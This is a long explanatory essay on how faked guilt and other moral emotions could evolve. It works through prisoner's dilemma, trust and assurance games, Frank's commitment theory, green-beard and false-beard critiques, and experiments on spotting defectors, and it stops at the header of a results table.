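# The evolution of deception and faked emotion in cooperative populations

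## What does it mean to fake an emotion, in evolutionary terms?

Guilt, sympathy, gratitude and remorse are moral emotions, which incline people to stay loyal to others even when they lose something by it. Other people can often see these emotions and use them to decide whom to trust. Someone can therefore benefit from showing the signs of an emotion without feeling it. Since the 1970s, biologists, economists and philosophers have asked how such pretence could evolve, how far it could spread and why it has not replaced genuine emotion. Much of their work uses evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how behaviours spread or die out when their success depends on what others do.

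An example from *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) shows the difficulty. Bob makes cupcakes for Allison, who pays him one cupcake a day. One day he steals an extra one. Allison is about to fire him, but he begs forgiveness, looks wretched, and keeps his job. If Bob really feels guilty, he will probably stop stealing, and both of them gain from her forgiveness. If he plans to steal again but apologizes just as convincingly, he gets the same forgiveness and the extra cupcakes too.

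So the faker does better than someone who is truly sorry. If Bob's children take after him, or if his workmates copy whoever is doing well, fakers should become more common. But as they do, Allison has less reason to believe any apology, and once nobody believes apologies, nobody gains by faking one. It seems, then, that neither guilt nor its imitation should last. Yet people still trust expressions of guilt to some degree, and some of those expressions are false.

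The biologist Robert Trivers gave the problem its modern form in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), where he argued that helping non-relatives can evolve if the help tends to be returned later. Cheats can exploit this arrangement, and Trivers explained much of human emotional life as a way of regulating it. Gratitude prompts people to return favours. Moral anger makes cheating less worthwhile. Guilt pushes a cheat who has been caught to make amends before others cut off all future help. But once these emotions steer behaviour, people can also benefit from imitating them well. By faking guilt, a cheat who plans to cheat again can persuade a wronged friend that the cheating is over. Selection then favours people who can detect the pretence, which in turn favours more convincing pretence.

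Trivers argued that some forms of dishonesty and hypocrisy are adaptations to the same system that produced guilt and gratitude. He held that everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies, and that development influences which ones appear. Most later models simplify this by treating the faker as a fixed type. Trivers explained sham emotion with a verbal argument, without a mathematical model, which can show that faking would benefit the faker but not how much faking a population could sustain.

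### Feeling and display

"Faking guilt" bundles together two traits, lacking the emotion and producing the display. A person can have either without the other.

| | Shows guilt | Does not show guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels guilt** | The sincere penitent | Someone who hides a bad conscience |
| **Does not feel guilt** | The faker | Someone with no guilt and no pretence of it |

The two traits also have different benefits. Lacking guilt makes it easier to keep cheating, but it doesn't earn forgiveness. Displaying guilt earns forgiveness, but a person who also feels it will tend to stop cheating. A faker gets both benefits by displaying guilt without feeling it, so an evolutionary account of faking has to explain how the two traits came together in one individual. Lacking guilt alone doesn't make someone a faker. People with psychopathy, for instance, seem to lack the normal capacity for guilt,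 which places them in the bottom row, but their column depends on whether they display it.

Guilt is easy to overlook when shame or coercion hides it. According to *The evolution of shame and guilt*, a person prone to shame tends to hide or deny a wrong, while a person prone to guilt tends to make amends. Volkov (2026), in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, describes citizens whom a dictatorship forces to inform on their neighbours. They feel immense guilt and want to stop, but their behaviour shows none of this, so they look exactly like people who feel nothing.

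The table leaves out conduct, which can vary independently of whether people feel or show guilt. The cell for people who do neither includes open defectors, who cheat without hiding it, and people who treat others well out of habit or calculation. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) includes both in a computer model, as agents that never feel guilt and either always cooperate or always defect. Feeling guilt doesn't guarantee better conduct either, since the same model has an agent that feels guilty every time it defects, suffers for it, and defects again.

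### The games and the dynamics

To find out which of these characters would spread, researchers need a simple stand-in for social life, and the usual one is the prisoner's dilemma. In its plainest form each of two players decides whether to help the other. Helping (cooperating) costs the helper *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. Refusing (defecting) costs nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs to one player are:

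| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| **Defect** | *b* | 0 |

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Whatever the partner does, defecting saves the player 1, so each has a reason to defect although both would be better off if neither did. (Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, use payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. That is this same game with 1 added to every outcome, which makes no difference to which strategy earns more.)

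The next ingredient is a rule for how the population changes. The standard one is the replicator equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, πᵢ is what that strategy earns on average, and π̄ is the average over the whole population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. The equation can describe successful parents passing on their genes or people copying whatever seems to work, and O'Connor uses it for both.

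Suppose now that everyone cooperates unconditionally, and that a few defectors appear and make up 1% of the population. Partners meet at random.

- A defector meets a cooperator 99% of the time and earns 0.99 × 2 = 1.98.
- A cooperator receives the same 1.98 but also pays 1 for helping, and so earns 0.98.
- The population average is 0.01 × 1.98 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.99.
- The defectors' share therefore grows at a rate of 0.01 × (1.98 − 0.99) = 0.0099, which is 99% of its current size per unit of time.

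A defector earns exactly *c* more than a cooperator in any mixture of the two. If *x* is the defectors' share, the equation therefore reduces to d*x*/d*t* = *cx*(1 − *x*), which is positive as long as both types are present, so defectors keep spreading until no cooperators remain. Everyone then earns 0, compared with 1 when everyone cooperated.

Biologists describe this result in terms of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that a few individuals playing another strategy cannot invade once it is common. In the model that Rosenstock and O'Connor study, unconditional cooperation is never stable, because a defector does better against a cooperator than another cooperator does. Unconditional defection is always stable, because a lone cooperator among defectors loses something by helping and gets nothing back.

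Cooperation is more likely to succeed when the same partners keep meeting, because players can respond to what their partners did. If each round leads to another with probability *n*, an encounter lasts 1/(1 − *n*) rounds on average, so a probability of 0.95 gives an average of 20 rounds. The harshest response is the "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs above and 20 rounds, two grim-trigger players earn 20 each, while a defector who meets a grim-trigger player earns 2 in the first round and nothing after that. A few defectors in a population of grim-trigger players therefore do very badly.

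The protection works only for a strategy that is already fairly common. A grim trigger loses 1 in the opening round against a defector, and when almost everyone defects, this happens in nearly every match. With these numbers, grim triggers come out ahead only if they make up more than 1 in 19 of the population, or about 5%. Below that share they die out. Both defection and guarded cooperation can persist once established, and which one prevails depends on the population's starting mix.

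Grim trigger is an extreme case of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with those judged to be cooperative and withholding help from the rest. Because real judgement is imperfect, McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, have conditional cooperators help open defectors by mistake in a fraction *s* of their interactions. With their illustrative values (*b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2), a rare open defector among conditional cooperators earns 0.3 a round, while the cooperators earn 1. The defector earns less because it is usually recognised, and a deceiver is a defector who tries to avoid this loss by passing for a cooperator.

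Mistakes also explain why these models include apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor let players sometimes defect by accident, as people do when they are tired or forget an agreement. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends a good partnership for ever. An apology lets both sides treat the defection as a mistake and carry on. A faker defects as a matter of policy and apologizes as if it had been an accident.

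Among unconditional cooperators, defectors have the same advantage whether they are rare or common, so they take over completely. Some other strategies do better the rarer they are, a property called negative frequency dependence. Deception is plausibly one of them, because people who have met few liars are easy to fool. McNally and Jackson model the simplest version, in which a deceiver's chance of going unrecognised is 1 minus the deceivers' share of the population. Deception then works 90% of the time when deceivers are 10% of the population, and 20% of the time when they are 80%. If the advantage falls to zero at some point as deceivers spread, they can persist as a minority.

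### From strategies to feelings

These games contain players, strategies and payoffs, but no emotions. "Guilt-prone" is a label for the strategy of playing grim trigger, apologising after defecting, and forgiving those who apologise. Applying the results to guilt takes an extra step, which O'Connor proposed in *The Evolution of Guilt* (2016) and Rosenstock and O'Connor state in general form. If a behaviour does well in an environment, and an emotion causes that behaviour in humans, then selection should favour the emotion in that environment too.

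Evidence from psychology supports the second premise for guilt. People who expect to feel guilty break fewer norms. People who do feel guilty apologise, give gifts and accept punishment, and those who see their guilt tend to punish less and forgive more. So if these behaviours are beneficial in a model, guilt would bring some benefit there too. Guilt might still be harmful overall, because it also leads people to confess to things that nobody would have discovered.

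O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, identifies a limit to this inference. Selection acts on behaviour, so an organism's inner workings matter only through the behaviour they cause, and anything else that caused the same behaviour would serve as well. Researchers must therefore know from observation which emotion they are explaining before they build the model. O'Connor points out that this makes it much easier to explain why a known trait evolved than to predict which trait will evolve. A successful model also does not show that the trait is innate. Guilt, for example, is shaped by biology, culture and upbringing.

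Volkov sets out two versions of an objection that philosophers have based on this limit. Justin D'Arms, who was hopeful about the method in general, objected that if some early models of fair sharing were the whole story, guilt would be redundant, because someone who took more than a fair share would only need to notice the lost returns. J. McKenzie Alexander went further and argued that no model of this kind can capture morality, since it can show only how people come to act as if they were punishing wrongdoers, not why they really punish. To illustrate the point, Volkov describes a world that the models would fit as well as they fit ours, in which people recite their strategies every morning and then carry them out with no moral motive.

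Rosenstock and O'Connor answer the objection that guilt is redundant. They argue that explaining the giraffe's long neck does not require showing that giraffes could have fed in no other way. Guilt did evolve, so the task is to find conditions under which it would have benefited those who felt it. This is fair, but it only explains how guilt could have evolved despite its disadvantages. It leaves open why people should have guilt when a calm estimate of the consequences might have led them to act the same way. The economist Robert Frank tries to fill that gap with his theory that emotions commit people to acts they would otherwise reason themselves out of.

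Volkov's own reply separates the feeling of guilt from the motivation that comes with it and from the resulting behaviour. No model can track what guilt feels like, but a modeller can write the motivation down as a rule, because psychologists commonly describe an emotion by what triggers it and what it inclines a person to do. Cimpeanu and colleagues do something similar by giving their agents a threshold for guilt. An agent that crosses it must give up some of its payoff to bring its guilt back down, and an agent with an infinite threshold never does. This is closer to an emotion than a bare strategy is, though selection still acts on a number subtracted from a payoff.

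The faker in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model always defects and always apologises for it. This describes both a cold manipulator and a man who feels real remorse after each theft but steals again the next morning, and the victim loses as much to either. In the model, the apology is false because the cooperation it normally predicts does not follow. The everyday idea of faking is narrower because it requires the feeling itself to be absent, and evidence about one kind of faking does not automatically apply to the other.

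Deception does not require intent, for the same reason. McNally and Jackson note that an individual can deceive without any beliefs about the effects of its actions, and they expect deliberate deception to be very rare in other species. A behaviour is deceptive if it leads others to misread the situation and the deceiver gains from their mistake. In humans the deceiver may even be sincere. Trivers later proposed that people deceive themselves partly because deliberate lying is mentally demanding and produces signs such as nervousness, which people who believe their own story do not show. Bob may therefore be harder to catch if he sincerely believes every Friday that he has stolen his last cupcake.

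## Why would selection favour real moral emotions over pretence?

People who are honest only because they have calculated the consequences will be dishonest when they expect to gain by it. Yet some of the best opportunities go to people whom others trust to stay honest even then. Robert Frank built his theory of the moral emotions around this fact in the 1980s.

The trust game, a standard experiment in economics, shows the problem. An investor has 3 euros and can keep them or hand them to a trustee. If the investor hands them over, the money doubles, and the trustee decides how much of the 6 euros to send back. The two will never meet again. A trustee who cares only about money would keep all 6, so an investor who expects this keeps the 3, and the trustee gets nothing. If the investor could be sure of getting 4 back, both would gain, because the investor would end up with 4 and the trustee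 with 2. A promise to return 4 doesn't help, since a trustee who meant to keep everything would promise the same.

It would help to be committed, that is, bound to an act that will not be in one's interest when the time comes. A trustee who would feel wretched about keeping the money, and whose face and manner show this, does worse than a cold trustee once she holds the 6 euros, because she sends 4 of them back. But investors hand their money to her and not to the cold trustee. Thomas Schelling analysed commitments of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the economist Jack Hirshleifer described emotions as "guarantors of threats and promises". Frank (1987) used the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*. A blush can expose a lie at a painful moment, but being a known blusher is a great advantage where people have to decide whom to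 trust. He developed the idea in a book, *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

The same logic covers threats. *Explaining Tastes*, an instructor's guide to a chapter of Frank's microeconomics textbook, gives the example of a petty theft that isn't worth the trouble of prosecuting. A thief who expects an enraged victim to pursue the matter anyway will steal from someone else. A national leader with a known taste for retaliation also deters attacks. Such commitments are beneficial on average, but they can be disastrous, for example if the leader retaliates after an accidental attack.

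Frank's claim is stronger than the usual advice that honesty is the best policy because cheats get caught. He defines an honest person as someone who doesn't cheat a partner even when nobody could punish it. Such a person gives up the gains from cheating, and nothing that happens afterwards makes up for the loss. The benefit comes earlier, when people choose their partners.

Frank also had to explain how the signs of emotion got started. A blush is no use to its owner until others can read it, and natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. He proposed that guilt began as a brake on impulse. Cheating often brings an immediate gain and a later loss, when the victim stops cooperating, and people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Guilt makes cheating feel bad immediately, so it would have helped people in repeated dealings even if nobody else could see it. Posture,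 voice and facial muscles happened to change along with the feeling. Other people gradually learned to read these changes, and selection then refined them for communication.

Better foresight would also have solved the impulse problem. According to Collins (2012), in the book review *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank's answer is path dependence: evolution modifies what already exists, and emotions that restrain impulses may have been easier to add than perfect foresight. But Collins thinks Frank gives calculation too little credit, because people in experiments adjust their honesty to the risk of getting caught.

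### What it costs to look

Frank's model reduces trust to a single meeting. Two people enter a joint venture, and each can cooperate or cheat. There is no second round and no punishment. Cooperators never cheat and defectors always do. The argument is easiest to follow with these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 6 | 2 |

If nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, partners meet at random. Let *h* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 4*h* on average, and a defector earns 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 2 + 4*h*. Defectors always earn 2 more, so they take over. At the other extreme, Frank imagined cooperators with a red C on their foreheads and defectors with a red D. Cooperators would then deal only with each other and earn 4, leaving defectors to deal with each other and earn 2, and defectors would die out. Since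 both kinds of people exist, people can presumably tell them apart, but imperfectly.

Frank therefore gave each person an observable sign, such as a way of blushing or a tone of voice. The sign has an inherited part, which differs on average between cooperators and defectors, and a random part. The two groups' distributions overlap, so some cooperators look shifty and some defectors look honest.

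An observer has less reason to trust someone who shows a sign of cooperativeness when cooperators are rare. Suppose a certain kind of blush is three times as common among cooperators as among defectors. If half the population cooperates, a person with that blush is a cooperator with probability 3/4. If only a tenth of the population cooperates, the probability is (0.1 × 3)/(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 1/4.

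The signs also have to work much better than chance. Let *p* be the chance that a cooperator has a cooperative partner and *q* the chance that a defector does. Cooperators earn 4*p* and defectors earn 2 + 4*q*, so cooperators earn more only if *p* − *q* is greater than 1/2. In a population that is half cooperators, suppose cooperators find each other 80% of the time, which leaves defectors with a cooperative partner 20% of the time. Cooperators then earn 3.2 and defectors 2.8. If cooperators find each other only 70% of the time, the payoffs are reversed, even though the signs still work far better than chance.

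Suppose instead that a careful look always reveals a person's type but takes time or effort that reduces earnings by 1. A cooperator who looks finds another cooperator and earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who doesn't look takes a random partner and earns 4*h* on average. The two are equal when 4*h* = 3, that is, when cooperators make up 75% of the population. Below that share, cooperators earn more by looking, and above it they earn more by taking a random partner.

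| Cooperators' share | Do cooperators look? | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 74% | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| 76% | No | 3.04 | 5.04 |
| 90% | No | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The population moves towards 75% cooperators from either side. When cooperators are scarcer than that, they check potential partners before dealing with them, so defectors can deal only with one another and cooperators increase. When cooperators are more common, they stop checking, and defectors exploit them until checking is worthwhile again. For the mix to stay near 75%, both types must earn the same over time. At that mix, cooperators earn 3 whether they check or not. Defectors earn 2 when cooperators check and 5 when they don't, which averages 3 if cooperators skip checking about a third of the time.

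*Explaining Tastes* uses the same model with different payoffs. Two cooperators earn 6 each, two defectors earn 4 each, and in a mixed pair the defector earns 8 and the cooperator 0. Goggles that reveal a person's type reduce the wearer's payoff by 1. With these payoffs, the population settles at 5/6 cooperators. But if two defectors earn 5.5 each instead of 4, the cooperators die out, because they earn only 5 with goggles and, without them, always earn less than defectors, whatever the mix of the population.

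So the 75% depends on the numbers chosen for the model. With the first set of payoffs and a look that costs *k*, cooperators settle at a share of 1 − *k*/4. They make up 87.5% of the population if looking costs 0.5, and 62.5% if it costs 1.5. Above a cost of 2, cooperators who look earn less than defectors paired with each other, and cooperation collapses. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank concludes more generally that the more it costs to detect character, the more defectors a society will have.

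The payoff from cheating a cooperator does not affect the mix of cooperators and defectors. If it were 10 instead of 6, cooperators would still stop checking their partners once cooperators made up 75% of the population, because that decision depends only on their own costs and losses. The only difference would be that defectors could survive if cooperators failed to check about one sixth of the time, instead of one third.

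The defectors in this example do well when nobody checks them, but they don't fake honesty, and anyone who checks can tell that they are defectors. The example explains how people with a conscience can persist alongside cheats, but it doesn't yet include a cheat who can fool someone who checks. In the version with overlapping signs, some defectors do look honest, but only by luck, and their children don't inherit the part of their appearance that was due to luck.

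### False beards

Biologists had already thought about signs that are inherited along with good behaviour. In 1964 William Hamilton, who worked out how selection can favour helping relatives, imagined a gene that gives its bearer a visible mark, enables the bearer to recognise the mark in others, and makes the bearer help them. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard, and such genes are now called green-beard genes. The gene can spread even if helping reduces the helper's own reproduction, because the help benefits others who carry copies of it.

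Green beards exist, and the most convincing ones are in microbes. When food runs short, cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather into a structure called a fruiting body. One gene, csA, makes the protein that sticks them together. A cell without the gene can't join the group. Sticking together is both the mark of a cooperator and part of the cooperation, so a cell can't easily have one without the other.

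A visible mark of helpfulness, such as a green beard, can be separated from the help itself. A "false beard" is an individual that has the mark but doesn't help. The biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West pointed out that Frank's model relies on a green beard without acknowledging it, and Heath and Rioux (2018), in *Recent trends in evolutionary ethics*, extended the criticism to several philosophers' accounts of how morality evolved. People can cooperate or defect, and they can look like cooperators or defectors, which makes four possible types. Frank's model includes cooperators who tend to look like cooperators and defectors who tend to look like defectors, but leaves out defectors who look like cooperators.

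Adding this type to the 75% example drives the cooperators out. Cooperators give up 1 unit of payoff to look carefully, see the right sign and go ahead. At first they earn 3 while the false beards earn 6. If *f* is the false beards' share of everyone who carries the sign, cooperators earn 4(1 − *f*) − 1 and false beards earn 6(1 − *f*) + 2*f*. Both amounts fall as false beards spread, but the false beards stay exactly 3 ahead. Eventually cooperators stop looking because they learn nothing from it, but that only narrows the gap to 2, the advantage defectors had when there were no signs.

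Frank's first defence was that the sign may be too complicated to copy. He compared a would-be faker to the viceroy butterfly, which resembles the monarch. Such a mimic has to evolve the resemblance gradually, and selection can't favour the early steps for the sake of a finished copy. Heath and Rioux reply that a false beard doesn't need to copy anything. It can be born to cooperators and inherit the whole display but lack the disposition to help. They also think it begs the question to call the emotions hard to fake, because anyone who could fake them would do better than someone who couldn't, so selection should have been making them easier to fake.

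His second defence was that cooperators can evolve too, so defectors must keep adapting. Theorists call this idea "beard chromodynamics": cooperators switch to a new colour of beard whenever defectors have copied the old one. A lone cooperator with a new colour has nobody to cooperate with, so at least two unrelated individuals must acquire the beard, the ability to recognise it and the disposition to help. A defector needs only one mutation to copy the new colour, and benefits at once. As a result, simulations with random mutation and well-mixed populations show long periods of selfishness, with short bursts of altruism that last until defectors copy the new colour.

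Cooperation is steadier in models that add another way for cooperators to meet. In one, offspring stay near their parents, so neighbours tend to be relatives. In another, individuals copy successful neighbours, and a new sign spreads faster than mutation can produce cheats. The second model makes sense for human culture, where a group can agree to change its secret handshake, but it suits guilt less well. A handshake is useful only if people can change it when they need to, whereas Frank valued blushing because people can't control it.

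The philosopher Richard Joyce tried to improve on Frank's account by basing his own on moral judgement. Someone who publicly calls an act wrong signals a commitment not to do it, and others may choose that person as a partner. Heath and Rioux reply that selection would favour people who make the judgement and then do as they please. In later work Joyce suggested that living by moral standards requires enough sacrifice to deter imitators, as apologies that require sacrifice do in some models of guilt.

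Experiments give the critics some support. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had people play prisoner's dilemmas and predict each other's choices. The players predicted better than chance, yet selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. Frank's model predicts this outcome when the signs are informative but not informative enough. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players. The result may depend on how much the players could learn about each other, so it counts against signs as informative as those in the experiment, but not against every sign people might use over a lifetime of dealing with others.

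Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, defended his proposal while accepting that it is related to the green-beard hypothesis. He set himself an "adaptive standard of rationality", under which economists may credit people with an unselfish taste only if they can plausibly show that the taste doesn't stop its owner from acquiring resources in a competitive environment. People who fake the signs of such a taste, known as false beards, threaten that condition.

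The pressure to detect cheats does not guarantee that real moral emotions will win out over pretence. Frank argued that selection for scrutiny should increase with the losses that cheats inflict. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* makes the parallel argument that selection for manipulation should increase with what a successful cheat gains. Detection and manipulation could stay evenly matched, or one could outpace the other.

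### Can one emotion hold sign and conduct together?

*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* offers the fullest reply on Frank's behalf. Its starting point is that Frank's book is about the evolution of emotions, while his formal model is about behaviour. In the book, sympathy makes people cooperate and also makes them look sympathetic. The paper draws this as a small causal diagram:

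behaviour ← emotion → sign

The cooperative behaviour and the sign go together because the emotion causes both, not because either causes the other. If a mutation stops someone from cooperating by damaging the emotion, the sign disappears too, so cooperators can recognise him as a defector and avoid him.

Biologists call a signal of this kind an index because it is physically tied to the quality it shows. Other signals stay honest because they take a lot of resources to produce or because others punish liars. A sincere smile needs neither protection if only a person with the right feeling can produce it. By the same argument, selection wouldn't remove the emotion as long as the sign attracts enough good partners, because people without the emotion would lose more by missing out on those partners than they would gain by not cooperating.

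This rules out false beards only if any mutation affecting the behaviour or the sign must act through the emotion, which is the very point in dispute. A mutation might weaken just one of the two arrows in the diagram. If it weakened the link between the emotion and behaviour, a person would still feel guilty and blush, but the guilt would no longer have much effect on what he does. The agent in Cimpeanu and colleagues' model that feels guilty and keeps defecting is much like this. Alternatively, a mutation could give people enough control over their faces to produce the sign without the emotion.

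The paper anticipates the objection that display and conduct may have separate mechanisms in the brain. It argues that selection usually modifies existing mechanisms instead of building independent ones, so the two probably share parts, and a change to a shared part will affect both. That is plausible, but it shows only that some mutations would affect both. A false beard, which has the display without the conduct, needs only one mutation that changes the conduct and leaves the display intact. The paper also accepts that many genes probably shape these emotions and that nobody knows which ones. This makes such a mutation harder to rule out, because more genes offer more places where it could occur.

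The reply would be stronger if it dropped its assumption that changes to the emotion affect only the sign and the behaviour. On Frank's account, guilt first evolved to keep people from cheating those who would remember it. If guilt still does this, a person whose guilt has less influence on his behaviour will do worse with regular partners. Suppose a false beard gains 2 in every one-off deal but loses 1 in every dealing with a regular partner, because he gives in to temptation and the partner retaliates. A weaker conscience then benefits him only if more than a third of his dealings are one-off. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how real guilt could survive without a perfect link between feeling and facial expression, partly because of its value among acquaintances. Strangers could then rely on it too.

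Frank argued that people who feel sympathy will look observably different, on average, from people who don't. His theory requires only this average difference, which can exist even if some people fake sympathy successfully. Collins doubts that the difference is large enough, because emotions seem easy to fake and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Fakers may fail to spread because others find them out too often, but in that case reputation explains much of what Frank attributed to facial expressions. Experiments on faces and remorse are needed to measure how closely feeling, display and conduct are linked, because the red-beard argument can't settle this.

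### Guilt changes the game

Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel, in *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), object to Frank's game theory. They argue that his cooperators are what the philosopher David Gauthier called constrained maximizers, people who look after their own interests but won't cheat others who have the same disposition. Following the game theorist Ken Binmore, they hold that no consistent mathematics exists for games with such players.

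The trouble lies in what the payoffs mean. In the theory of rational choice, a player's payoffs already include everything the player cares about. Someone who would rather cooperate with a cooperator, because cheating would feel terrible, doesn't have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in the first place. Suppose guilt makes cheating a cooperative partner feel as bad as losing 3. The 6 is then worth only 3 to the cheat, and the game as the players experience it becomes:

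| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. Each player wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so the outcome now depends on how confident each player is that the other will cooperate. If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Cooperating is better only when *p* is above 2/3, so even two conscientious people will cheat each other if each thinks the other is less likely than that to cooperate.

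Ross and Dumouchel think Frank found something real but described it wrongly. They argue that emotions can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. They also reject the ordinary idea that emotions are inner states. On their view, emotions are social signals, governed by culturally evolved conventions, and people use signals such as an angry look or a show of sympathy to settle which game they are playing. This would make it hard even to describe faking in the everyday sense of showing an emotion without feeling it. A cheat would have to be someone who joins in the convention and then doesn't act on it.

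Their objection is right about rational players, whose payoffs stand for preferences. It has less force against the evolutionary argument, where payoffs stand for offspring or resources, because feeling remorse doesn't in itself reduce either. Two people can have the feelings of an assurance game while the material results are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, since an animal's feelings don't have to match its reproductive interests. Changing the game therefore removes the contradiction but not the material advantage of faking guilt. Anyone who shows the guilt without feeling the loss of 3 still collects the full 6.

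Akdeniz and van Veelen revived the commitment theory in 2021 by asking why humans cooperate so much more than other primates. The usual explanations, kinship and repeated interaction, may not explain the difference. Members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups, and human interactions don't seem to be more repeated. Humans may instead differ in the kind of game they play. They make a living by planning ahead and working together, so one person often has to act first and rely on another to do their part later. The trust game has this form, and commitment can be an advantage in such games.

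Commitment can change how a present partner behaves, or it can attract partners who have a choice. Both effects favour a person who returns money in the trust game, but they conflict in the ultimatum game, where a proposer suggests how to divide 4 euros and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro. One who would angrily refuse anything under 2 euros will get 2 from a proposer who knows this, but a proposer who can choose between responders will avoid the angry one.

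Real people turn down low offers at a cost to themselves, whereas chimpanzees in a comparable experiment did not. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this is hard to explain by selection for kindness, because refusing an offer hurts both players and so isn't cooperative in any useful sense. Selection for helping relatives should also make people care about someone to the same degree whether that person has more or less than they do, so it wouldn't make them generous when they are ahead and vengeful when they are behind. A theory of commitment explains both why people return money they could keep and why they take revenge.

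Akdeniz and van Veelen have two answers to the objection that people in experiments behave as if they will meet again because in ordinary life they usually do. People distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that aren't, and a cautious cheat could defect at the first meeting and start cooperating only if the partner turned up again. They add that even close acquaintances may face a major test of loyalty only once in many years. Small favours may then be repeated often enough to support reciprocity while large ones are not, and a visible conscience would be most valuable for the large ones.

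They accept that once a committed type is established, mutants that only seem committed ("false beards") would have an advantage when judgement is imperfect. They propose to set this problem aside and look at what people do. Since people refuse unfair offers and return money, they argue, humans must somehow have managed to commit, and the interesting question is how. This is a sensible research strategy, and it gives reason to believe that the dispositions exist, but it doesn't explain what keeps imitators from replacing the people who have them. The behaviour could be stable because the signs of commitment are hard to fake or because most people's cheating is discovered, or it could be in slow decline. Experiments that record only what people do with a few euros can't distinguish between these possibilities.

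### Kindness that doesn't calculate

People judge how others decide as well as what they decide. A friend who agrees to help before asking what it involves seems more trustworthy than one who first works out what they stand to lose. The "cooperate without looking" model shows why this judgement could be reasonable, and why the first kind of friend might benefit.

One version has a single encounter with four steps. Chance first decides whether the first player faces a small or a large temptation. She then chooses whether to find out which it is. The second player sees whether she looked, but not what she found, and decides whether to continue or leave. If he stays, she cooperates or defects.

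Suppose one player gains 10 by cooperating. Nine times out of ten, defecting would bring her only 5, but one time in ten it would bring 30. Her partner gains 10 if she cooperates and loses 200 if she defects, and both get nothing if he leaves.

- If she looks, she will cooperate nine times out of ten and defect the tenth time. He can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so he leaves.
- If she doesn't look, defecting would bring her 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 on average. Cooperating brings 10, so she cooperates and he is safe to stay.

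She therefore earns 10 by not looking and nothing by looking. These numbers are only an illustration, but in general, large temptations must be rare and giving in to them must do the other person enormous harm. Mutual trust is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. In a related version of the model, it also emerges when players learn or evolve. That work applies the idea to love, to friends who don't keep track of favours, and to people's admiration for those who stick to their principles.

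In this model, the moral emotions have a different function from the one Frank gave them. Frank's honest person sees that he would gain by cheating and chooses not to. The person who cooperates without looking never learns that she would gain by cheating, so she has no temptation to resist, and given what she knows, cooperating is in her interest. A warm and immediate impulse to help would be a good way to keep her from looking, since sympathy directs attention to the other person's need and away from what she would give up by helping.

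It also changes what a faker has to do. Someone who stays ignorant and then defects earns 7.5, which is less than cooperating earns, so a faker can't gain by dropping only the cooperation, as the wearer of a false beard can. A faker could gain by looking in secret. Cooperating when the temptation is small and defecting when it is large would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. The equilibrium holds only because the second player can see whether the first one looked. In real life he would have to judge from signs such as a delayed answer or a question about what cooperating would involve, and a practised deceiver may learn to avoid these.

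## How well can people fake emotions and detect the fakes?

Frank's theory works only if people can tell cooperators from defectors who are trying to seem cooperative. In his joint venture, cooperators earn more than defectors only if their chance of finding a cooperative partner exceeds the defectors' chance by more than 1/2. Much of the research on first impressions can't test whether people can spot such defectors, because the people in the photographs or videos had no reason to hide anything. Some experiments come closer because participants are told about the game in advance, which gives anyone who plans to defect a reason to seem friendly before it starts.

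### Guessing what a stranger will do

Frank ran an experiment of this kind in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They let 99 students who had not met before talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Two cooperators earned $2 each and two defectors $1 each, but if one defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned $3 and the cooperator nothing. Each student also guessed what the other two would do, and these guesses were more accurate than chance.

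Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of Frank's group and two other teams, for about 700 participants in all. They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player expects cooperation from someone who then cooperates, divided by the odds that a player expects it from someone who then defects. Random guessing gives a ratio of 1.

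| Experiment | Participants | Conversation | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
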